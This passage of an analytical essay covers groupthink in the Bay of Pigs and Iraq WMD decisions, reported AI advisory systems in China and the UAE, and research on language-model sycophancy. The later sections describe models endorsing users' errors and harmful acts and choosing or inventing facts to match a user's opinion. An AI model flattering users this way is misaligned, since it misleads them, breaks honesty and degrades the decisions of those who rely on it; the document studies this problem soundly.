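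Kennedy asked for several revisions, mainly to hide the American role. In March the CIA moved the landing from Trinidad, on the south coast, to the Bay of Pigs, a sparsely populated swamp about 100 miles to the west. Near Trinidad, the exiles could have escaped into the mountains if beaten and joined other guerrillas, and this had made the plan easier for Kennedy to accept. On 29 March he asked whether they could still do something similar. Richard Bissell, the CIA official behind the plan, replied that the whole force would have to withdraw. Bissell was right, but his answer apparently changed nothing. The inquiry after the invasion found that Kennedy and his senior officials had relied heavily on the idea that the exiles could turn to guerrilla warfare.

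On 16 April, the day before the landing, Kennedy took the advice of his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and put off a second air strike on Castro's airfields. Rusk offered to let two CIA officials object to the president directly, but they saw no point. Castro's remaining aircraft sank two of the invaders' ships, and by 19 April the exiles had run out of ammunition and lost the beachhead.

### Janis's explanation

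In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis asked how President Kennedy's able advisers could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. He blamed groupthink, in which the wish for agreement overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. Janis distinguished this from fear, because a frightened adviser deliberately hides his doubts, while a victim of groupthink talks himself out of them. He expected that as a group grew closer, its members would be less afraid to speak but more prone to groupthink, so a friendly cabinet could be in more danger than a quarrelsome one.

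In the theory's later form, seven conditions make groupthink likely. The group is cohesive, cut off from outsiders and made up of people who think alike. Its leader promotes a favourite option, and it has no methodical way of comparing options. Its members are under stress from an outside threat and have low self-esteem, for instance after a recent failure. Janis also described eight symptoms of groupthink, with examples from Kennedy's advisers and from those of his successor, Lyndon Johnson, during the Vietnam War.

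| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers thought they could keep the American role secret even after news of the plan leaked |
| Explaining away warnings | Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to talks, and that four more would do it if six did not |
| Belief in the group's morality | Kennedy let Senator William Fulbright voice his misgivings, then changed the subject |
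| Stereotypes of the enemy | Kennedy's advisers believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force |
| Pressure on doubters | Johnson greeted one sceptical aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, objected in writing but hardly spoke in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and the defence secretary had very different assumptions about the plan and did not compare them |
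| Mindguards, who shield the group from bad news | Rusk did not pass on objections from three officials outside the group |

In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant*, Schlesinger told Kennedy that the world would blame the United States for the operation, however well it was disguised. Janis notes that Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but let the CIA rebut each doubt at once instead of asking who else shared it. At the most important meeting, Kennedy polled his advisers but did not call on Schlesinger.

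### What Kennedy changed in 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy handled the crisis with a committee, the ExComm, which was smaller than the full National Security Council and, according to History in Pieces, let him bring in outside advisers as needed. He stayed away from some meetings so members would speak more freely, and they split into smaller groups to work out rival options. Because the membership was much the same as in 1961, Janis credited such changes with preventing a second fiasco. He recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at first, have separate groups study the same question, assign someone to argue against the majority, and hold a "second-chance" meeting where members can raise remaining doubts.

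The peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis is weak evidence that the committee's procedures worked. The psychologist Clark McCauley argued in 1989 that the committee first agreed quickly on a tough military response, a decision he classed as groupthink, and only then compared the options carefully and chose a naval blockade. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recent histories also tend to describe the crisis as nearly catastrophic and its outcome as lucky.

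### Tests of the theory

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the most thorough historical test of groupthink, a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. The study covered Janis's seven original cases and three more that he had suggested. For each case, coders used a Q-sort, ranking a fixed set of statements by how well they described the decision-makers as historians had portrayed them. Tetlock's team then compared the rankings with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making. All seven original cases matched Janis's classification. Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fitted groupthink, but President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not, so a fairly careful group's decision can still end in disaster.

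A statistical analysis of the ten cases linked groupthink to faulty leadership and procedures. It found that cohesion, which Janis had considered the most important condition, had little effect. Because the data came from historians' accounts, the findings may agree with Janis's partly because both drew on the same published versions of events.

Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth studied 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. They found in 1987 that decisions with more procedural errors, such as a poor search for information, tended to have worse results for American interests. *Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996) examined the same crises to find what had led to the errors. Five conditions mattered: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, an inflated view of the group, closed minds and pressure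 to conform. Having similar members or a recent failure did not matter. Schafer and Crichlow's *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002) found that the situation a group faced mattered very little, while its structure and handling of information were related to the outcome. Hindsight could inflate such links, since people who know that a decision ended badly are more likely to describe the process as careless.

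Laboratory experiments also support the theory's claims about leaders. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order, and each member had some facts that the others lacked. Groups with a directive leader mentioned fewer of these facts and proposed fewer solutions. In an experiment by Carrie Leana, groups had to decide which employees to lay off. Groups with directive leaders adopted the leader's choice, although their members privately agreed with it less. Seven experiments tested the role of cohesion and, according to Esser, gave it weak or mixed support at best.

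Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, count fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first quarter-century. Few of the experiments produced worse decisions, and no study confirmed the full theory, in which certain conditions cause symptoms of groupthink and those symptoms cause bad decisions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a leader's stated preference narrows discussion, even among volunteers with nothing to fear from the leader, than that it leads to bad decisions.

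Kramer (1998) raised a deeper objection in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had not had. He concluded that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis thought, and that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political damage each might do them. This fits the State Department's record, which shows that Kennedy worried about the embarrassment of disbanding the exile force and about accusations that he had thrown away the last good chance to stop Cuba from becoming communist. McCauley likewise found that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions some members went along in public without being persuaded. Schlesinger never believed in the Bay of Pigs plan, so his silence was closer to a mild form of the yes-man problem than to groupthink as Janis defined it.

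### The judgments on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that these judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The committee blamed a "group think" dynamic in which analysts presumed that Iraq had active programmes, read ambiguous evidence as proof and discounted evidence to the contrary. The agencies had formal procedures for challenging assumptions but did not use them.

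The committee used "groupthink" more loosely than Janis did. He described a small group whose members wanted to preserve their unity, while several large agencies produced the estimate. The agencies' shared presumption also had more ordinary causes. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and Saddam was deliberately keeping his neighbours unsure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, the CIA had no spies of its own in Iraq and came to rely on defectors and foreign services.

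It is harder to establish whether political pressure also distorted the analysis. The WMD Commission (2005), a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments on Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that policymakers had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it did find that the analysts' working environment discouraged scepticism. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the commission had ignored existing claims of pressure. It also quoted the commission's finding that the daily reports to the president seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep him interested. An agency that tailors its reports to hold a leader's interest acts somewhat like a courtier, even if nobody has threatened it.

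An earlier Carnegie report, excerpted in *Intelligence Failures* (2004), also found that the October 2002 estimate's departure from previous assessments suggested, but did not prove, undue political influence. However, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, doubting that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, the bureau's head, Carl Ford, told the commission that he had discussed the possibility that it had not with senior officials before the war. The administration therefore had access to a correct warning on the nuclear question, as Saddam had on the danger of war in 1990.

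Better analysis would not have stopped leaders from exaggerating to the public what analysts had told them. Silberman said that his commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, as Knight Ridder's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* reported. The Senate committee later did examine this, and its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said in 2008 that the administration had repeatedly presented as fact intelligence that was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent", according to FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

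British inquiries found a similar mixture. *After the Butler Report* (Davis and Persbo, 2004) notes that Lord Butler's review found the government had stretched the evidence to its "outer limits" and blamed groupthink rather than individuals. The larger Chilcot inquiry (2016) concluded that neither the intelligence chiefs nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons or programmes. It found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text of the government's 2002 dossier on them, but it judged that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. The shared assumption is thus well documented in both countries, but the evidence of direct pressure on analysts is thin, partly because leaders do not need to give orders to analysts who already know what they want to hear.

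### Correction before and after a mistake

The institutions that distinguish a democracy from an autocracy did little to prevent the Bay of Pigs invasion or the Iraq war. The press reported the Cuban plan before the invasion, and Senator Fulbright told Kennedy's advisers in person that it was wrong, but they went ahead. In 2002 Congress authorised force against Iraq, relying on the same intelligence agencies as the president. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, later conceded that Congress might not have done so with correct information.

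These institutions worked better afterwards. Kennedy publicly took responsibility for the Bay of Pigs, and within two months an inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor had reported to him on what went wrong, including that the Joint Chiefs had seemed to approve a plan they had reservations about. The inquiry was hardly independent, since its four members included the president's brother Robert and the head of the CIA. It also left alone the larger aim of bringing down Castro, which the government reaffirmed in May 1961 after a meeting at which Robert Kennedy was "slamming into anyone who suggested that we go slowly". The Senate published its first findings on Iraq 16 months after the invasion, and Britain's Chilcot inquiry did not report until 2016. Voters did not quickly punish the error. They re-elected George W. Bush in 2004 and Tony Blair in 2005, although they had many other issues to weigh.

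Dissenters also survived, unlike Peng Dehuai and Saddam's health minister. Chester Bowles, one of the three officials whose objections Rusk withheld, lost his post as under-secretary of state later in 1961 but then became ambassador to India. Robin Cook resigned from the British cabinet in March 2003, told parliament that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense, and kept his seat.

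Groups may decide more carefully when their members know they will have to answer for the decision. In a 1991 experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, groups played prison administrators dealing with a riot. Groups whose members expected to account for their choices found agreement harder to reach, shared influence more equally and made better and less risky decisions. In a second experiment, accountability had similar effects on discussion in groups of men but not in groups of women.

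### One model, many advisers

If an autocrat's advisers lost their fear, they could still share a false assumption, as American and British analysts did in 2002. An AI model could add another. Asking several people for advice helps because their errors partly cancel out, and the benefit shrinks if they all get their information from the same place. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate how long a war will last, with a typical error of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two advisers' errors. The variance of the error in their average is

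σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If twelve advisers are each typically wrong by ten weeks and their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about three weeks. If they all consult the same model and the correlation between their errors rises to ρ = 0.5, the average is typically wrong by more than seven weeks, and adding more advisers would not bring it below seven.

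*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. When many people consult the same few models, the number of independent opinions falls towards the number of models. Using a different company's model does not help if the models make the same mistakes. The argument holds only if people absorb the models' errors, which they may not do.

Experiments give partial evidence that people adapt to AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language models repeatedly described things to one another. People at first resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, but pressure to conform increasingly overcame this resistance as the AI agents converged on the group's usual wording. That experiment concerned shared language, where agreement is useful in itself, rather than facts. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from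 panels of AIs on questions about income, criminal reoffending and dating. When all five AIs on a panel agreed, they were usually right, and people did well by agreeing with them. A near-even split left people uncertain and undermined their decisions. Following a unanimous panel would do harm, however, if its members shared an error.

Neither experiment gave a group of officials a single model that was confidently wrong, so the danger to governments remains an inference. The Iraq estimate suggests that the danger would lie in agencies relying on the same model. The State Department's analysts saw the weakness of the nuclear case because they judged the evidence separately from the CIA. If both agencies had started from the same model's summary of that evidence, Ford might have had no dissent to report.

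## What autocratic states are reported to use AI advice for

Officials who all consult the same AI model may all repeat its mistakes, but this matters only if they consult it on serious questions. Most available evidence of such use in autocracies comes from China and the United Arab Emirates, and some of it is weak. A government can announce a system that it has not built, and researchers can publish a design that nobody adopts. A purchase request shows that an office wanted a system and had some money for it. A trial shows that a system ran, usually under conditions its developers chose. Confirming use requires evidence of what officials do with a system, and even officials who use one may ignore its advice.

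| System | Who gets the advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign ministry's prediction platform, 2018 | Ministry officials | Use reported by the developer's side; the ministry confirmed only a plan |
| Chinese army's forecasting and planning tools, 2023–24 | Commanders and their staffs | Purchase requests |
| Language models for Chinese military intelligence | Analysts | Research and patents, with some likely purchases |
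| Chinese assistant for amphibious landings | Field commanders | Trial in simulation |
| Emirati National Artificial Intelligence System, 2026 | Cabinet and federal boards | Announcement, then official statements that it is in place |
| Emirati AI agents, 2026 onwards | Nobody, since they would do the work themselves | Announced plan, with the first services chosen |

### A prediction platform in China's foreign ministry

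The South China Morning Post's 2018 article *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour* reported that China's foreign ministry was already using an early AI system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The ministry's department of external security affairs operated the system, called the "geopolitical environment simulation and prediction platform". It drew on many government databases and used neural networks to estimate the risk of events such as political upheaval or terrorist attacks. A researcher at the academy told the newspaper that officials had used it to vet "nearly all foreign investment projects" in recent years.

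The newspaper did not name the researcher, who worked for the institution that had built the platform. The ministry confirmed only that it planned to use AI. Vetting investments is also a much narrower job than helping to make foreign policy, which is how the headline described the platform's role. The researcher said the platform could not make strategic decisions. She said the academy was building a version to support such decisions, but gave no completion date. It is unclear whether the academy finished that version, or whether the ministry still uses the original.

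Feng Shuai, a researcher in Shanghai, told the newspaper that such a system would be free of fear, passion and concern for honour. The people around it would still be subject to all three. According to the article, an operator can change the results by altering some settings, so an official who knew that a leader favoured a project could adjust them until the risk looked acceptable. Other agencies had also kept some of their data from the ministry, and no forecasting method can make up for the missing information.

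A later story in the same newspaper shows how inaccurate reports about Chinese AI can be. It said army researchers had tested a military AI on commercial language models from Baidu and iFlytek. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* checked the story against the researchers' journal paper and found no military AI. The researchers had asked the two chatbots a question and received an answer, as any member of the public could.

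### What the Chinese army has asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes some of its purchase requests so that companies can bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The total includes requests for robots, self-driving vehicles and virtual-reality equipment, so it greatly overstates the demand for AI advice. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests for decision-support systems, software that gathers information, forecasts or compares options for a person who decides. Many requests were too vague to classify, and others covered several uses.

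The requests closest to policy advice were for forecasting. The PLA wanted software to collect news, social media posts and business data and predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One request was for a tool to tabulate certain kinds of events and predict how they would develop. Another was for help for operational commanders planning a response to "major international and domestic events". Other requests were for tools much closer to the battlefield, including one to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

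Forecasts based on foreign news could reach a commander without passing through subordinates who want to please him, much as satellite estimates of the harvest could have bypassed Mao's provincial secretaries. The forecasts would help less with judging the condition of the PLA's own units, because most of that information comes from the units themselves.

The requests show what parts of the PLA wanted, but not whether a supplier delivered it or an officer used it. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The study does not cover classified purchases, which might include the most important systems. Outsiders would also find the study hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not cite them individually.

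Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values these systems partly because it considers its officers weak. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) similarly describes AI wargames and planning software as a substitute for the combat experience that Chinese commanders lack. If the software worked, it would ease the loyalty-competence trade-off, since a ruler could promote loyal generals and use the software to make up for some of the skill they lack.

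Published results do not yet show that AI advice works. According to The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, a Chinese system in a simulated amphibious assault made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders and picked out relevant information with 90% accuracy. Neither figure measures whether its decisions were better. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders lack the reliable access to information needed to judge accurately how far Chinese forces have adopted AI.

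### Language models for intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts decide which facts go into a report and how much confidence to express in them. An AI that helps them can therefore influence what a leader is told, even if the leader never uses it. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined patents, purchase records, military journals and contractors' publicity. He found that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had designed intelligence tools based on language models and had "likely" bought some.

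Researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and other institutions adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to analyse public sources. In their 2024 paper, they wrote that existing models made up too much to be suitable for direct use in such work. That December, a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on a more ambitious system, which would learn from intercepted communications, agents' reports and satellite imagery and assist at every step of intelligence work. The application doesn't establish that the institute had a working system.

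One proposal dealt directly with distorted judgement. In 2023 researchers at the academy suggested that a language model could offer analysts alternative scenarios and check their conclusions for bias. They also warned that such models handle uncertain and biased information poorly. Haver adds that a model built to conform to party ideology could make analysis less objective.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of military procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day. Several companies had won contracts for these purchases. Haver also cites a defence contractor that claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek model for analysing public sources, though a contractor has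 an obvious reason to advertise such a sale.

The clearest statement of actual use that Cheung and Lau report comes from a senior engineer at the institute that designs some of China's fighter aircraft, who said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. That use has little to do with advice. Chinese police were testing DeepSeek too, but mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Military researchers had doubts about giving it a larger role. Some reported that one of the smaller models sometimes produced risky tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and others criticised tests that relied on very small samples.

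### The army newspaper's warning about flattery

In June 2026 the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned that the tendency of AI models to endorse even blatant errors was a "severe threat" to military operations (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). It attributed this sycophancy to the way developers train models and to feedback from users. It said a model could reinforce a commander's prejudices, distort its assessment to support a choice he had already made, and ignore the alternatives. According to the newspaper, this would make miscalculation more likely as the PLA brought generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

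A sensible general discounts the enthusiasm of a staff officer who wants promotion, but he may be less skeptical when an AI agrees with him, because it has no career to protect. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) examined the same risk for armed forces in general, not only China's, including those that use AI to choose targets.

The warning shows that the PLA is willing to discuss the problem of AI flattery in public, but Liu reports no case of an AI misleading a Chinese commander. PLA Daily also did not apply the argument to the country's leader, Xi Jinping. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and owns the newspaper.

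In November, PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argued that AI had hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain of command rather than removing it. A month later, the newspaper's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), on the skills commanders need in an age of algorithms, argued that human judgement could not be replaced in decisions about war.

The PLA's official position has long been that a human commander has the final say. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for set phrases. Articles about AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, and those stating that a human commander has the final say rose from 45 to 153. These counts cover only what the PLA is prepared to print, so they can't be used to tell what officers think or how they use the software.

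Xi has meanwhile been removing experienced commanders, whom the newspaper calls indispensable. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August only two of the commission's seven members remained: Xi and an officer who had spent his career in discipline inspection.

Lim argues that the purges will also damage the AI that is supposed to make up for lost expertise. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and planning software that relies on their reports will treat the exaggerations as facts. Such a system would have counted the freshly painted vehicles that would not start in Saddam Hussein's Iraq as working. Software that identifies ships from satellite images is much less exposed, because its main data doesn't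 come from officers who are afraid to report problems.

False reporting already appears to be a concern. In late 2025 the commission introduced disciplinary rules that banned units from faking their readiness for war or inventing exercise results. The Chinese phrase for data fabrication appeared in PLA Daily six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Lim found no article that linked the fear caused by purges to the quality of data for military AI, although such an article would be hard to publish in the commission's own newspaper. His argument remains a prediction, since he does not identify a system that gave bad advice because officers had given it false information.

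### An AI member of the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, has announced an AI adviser much nearer the top of government. On 20 June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, who also rules Dubai, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). The system would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government*. Its tasks were to support decisions, produce immediate analyses and make policy more effective. The newsletter says the rollout followed successful trials with the cabinet, but it is unclear what counted as success.

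The government now describes the system as in place. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* calls it an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates its deployment to January 2026. This is stronger evidence than the original announcement, but it still comes from a government that wants to be known as a leader in AI and a trade newsletter that follows its announcements.

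How much the prime minister could learn from such a system would depend on where its information came from. If it could check a minister's figures against independent data during a meeting, ministers would find it harder to hide a failure. If it had only the ministries' own reports, it would produce summaries faster but with the same omissions. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said in January 2026 that AI may inform decisions but that responsibility and authority must stay with people (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

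In a separate plan from 2026 that goes beyond advice, the government intends to introduce AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors and services within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* describes their purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". That is hard to reconcile with Al Hammadi's statement unless officials remain answerable for what the agents decide. According to the office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the cabinet has approved a list of federal services for the first phase. An agency could meet the target by automating a few routine tasks, so reaching it would not necessarily mean that agents make half of all decisions.

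The agents could still change what rulers hear. An official who handles complaints or permits also notices when a policy is failing, and may report this or conceal it. If an agent takes over the work, its records replace some of the official's reports, and the accuracy of those records will depend on how the government designs the agent.

The government has also changed the body that prepares cabinet decisions. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council* says the renamed council will review policies and draft laws from federal bodies, make recommendations to the cabinet, and supervise projects that extend the use of AI across the government. The same people will therefore promote AI and review the policies of the bodies that use it, which may make them slow to report when it gives bad advice.

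### How close the advice comes to a ruler

The Chinese evidence concerns ministry officials, intelligence analysts, commanders and their staffs. Their work can influence Xi if it goes into a paper he reads, but by then people have chosen what to include and how to phrase it. The South China Morning Post noted in 2018 that China's most senior leaders make the final decisions on important diplomatic matters, and that AI's influence would depend on how much they trusted it. The Emirati system advises a cabinet whose prime minister is the ruler of Dubai, but its advice does not necessarily reach the federation's most powerful figure, President Mohamed bin Zayed, the ruler of Abu Dhabi.

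There is even less evidence about Russia. Accounts of how news of the war in Ukraine reaches Vladimir Putin give no sign that he takes advice from an AI, though the agencies that brief him may use one.

None of these reports shows an AI's analysis changing a top leader's decision. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because purchase requests, patents and press releases would not record it. A ruler could also consult an ordinary chatbot without a contract or an announcement. To establish that an AI had changed his mind, historians would need to know what he intended beforehand, what answers he got and what he did next. Saddam Hussein's tapes provide some evidence of this kind about his decisions, but nobody has comparable records for Xi, Putin or the rulers of the Emirates.

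## Why language models tell users what they want to hear

Many experiments have tested how language models respond to ordinary users, though no ruler's conversations with one have become public. On the whole, the models agree with users too readily, at least partly because the people who rated the models' answers during training liked agreement.

### From ratings to flattery

In the first step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analyses 15,000 such comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had a language model compare the answers on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. But people also favoured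 truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Second, developers train a separate program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the most common version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If people choose A 56% of the time, its score is therefore 0.24 higher than B's.

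Third, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, while limiting how far it departs from its earlier behaviour. Let β be the strength of this adjustment. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the model gives A rather than B by

e^(β(*r*A − *r*B))

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model agrees with mistaken users half the time and that raters prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time. With β = 5, training raises the model's rate of agreement to 77%, turning the raters' slight preference into a strong tendency. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time at the start, the same training would raise that to about 3%. Models are therefore most open to this distortion on questions where they were already unsure.

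In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a general mathematical account of how training on ratings affects sycophancy and test it on publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Agreement rose on the questions where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and more flattering on others.

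Raters may reward agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the second cause is strongest when the person asking the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

### Effects on users' judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what their users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had blamed, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying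 a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received affirming replies felt 62% and 43% more "in the right" in the two imagined-dispute experiments, and 25% more in the third. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

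Participants rated the affirming replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return to the same source. In one experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who considered their adviser objective, and many described a model that had merely repeated their views as "fair" or "honest".

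These experiments compared a chatbot that affirmed users with one that disapproved of their actions. They did not include a group that received no advice, so they cannot show whether consulting a flattering chatbot leaves people with worse judgment than consulting nobody.

### Users who expect flattery

In Egorov and Sonin's 2026 model of political advice, where the AI balances accuracy against how the user feels, users who know that the AI flatters them can only partly correct for it. If they underestimate how much it tilts its answers towards what they would like to believe, they mistake the tilt for information, so people with different politics come to disagree about facts. Users who correct for the tilt still learn less, because the AI's answers vary less with the facts.

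For example, a minister might ask an AI about the harvest in two provinces, one 10% short and the other 30% short. If the AI calls both shortfalls "manageable" and he expects flattery, he will assume that both are somewhat worse, but he still cannot tell which province needs grain. Canice Prendergast's model of human yes-men, which economists have applied to the Great Leap Forward, has a similar result.

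Egorov and Sonin also predict that better-informed users receive more informative and less tilted advice. Greater sophistication helps users interpret what the AI tells them but can make the messages themselves worse. The tilt does the most damage when a user's hopes and expectations diverge, so a general who wants to win but fears he will lose is more exposed to it than one who expects victory. These predictions are theoretical and depend on the AI having the two aims the economists assume.

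*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates long conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence. The user starts out undecided about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a neighbouring army will fight. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot draws two facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one mentions whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent a fact.

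A user who believes the chatbot to be impartial treats each fact as changing the odds by a factor of 1.5. Once he has heard twelve more facts for the false answer than for the true one, he is over 99% sure of the false answer. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became this sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that always flattered, because the user's first opinion decided the outcome. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

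Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a chatbot can still mislead the user by choosing which true facts to report. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the opinion, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

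Warning the user also helped only partly. A user who knew that the chatbot might flatter, and estimated from its replies how often it did, was misled much less often. If the chatbot could invent facts, the most dangerous kind flattered him about half the time or less, because he quickly noticed constant flattery and stopped learning from it. He found selective truths harder to detect than inventions. With both protections, the risk was small but still higher than with an impartial chatbot.

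### A flattering chatbot that improved decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compares decisions people made after consulting a chatbot with decisions they made alone. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked for about three minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. For others, they talked to a version that was also instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. They made the rest without a chatbot.

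The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It tended to flatter users on all 30 tasks, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported their initial leaning. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. Talking to it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The experimenters surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to widen.

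The best explanation is that the chatbot also raised points against the user's leaning, the ones the user was most likely to have missed. In conversations with the more flattering version, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the gap between people with opposite leanings was about as wide as if they had decided alone. The extra flattery therefore cancelled the benefit of a narrower gap but did not push people to new extremes.

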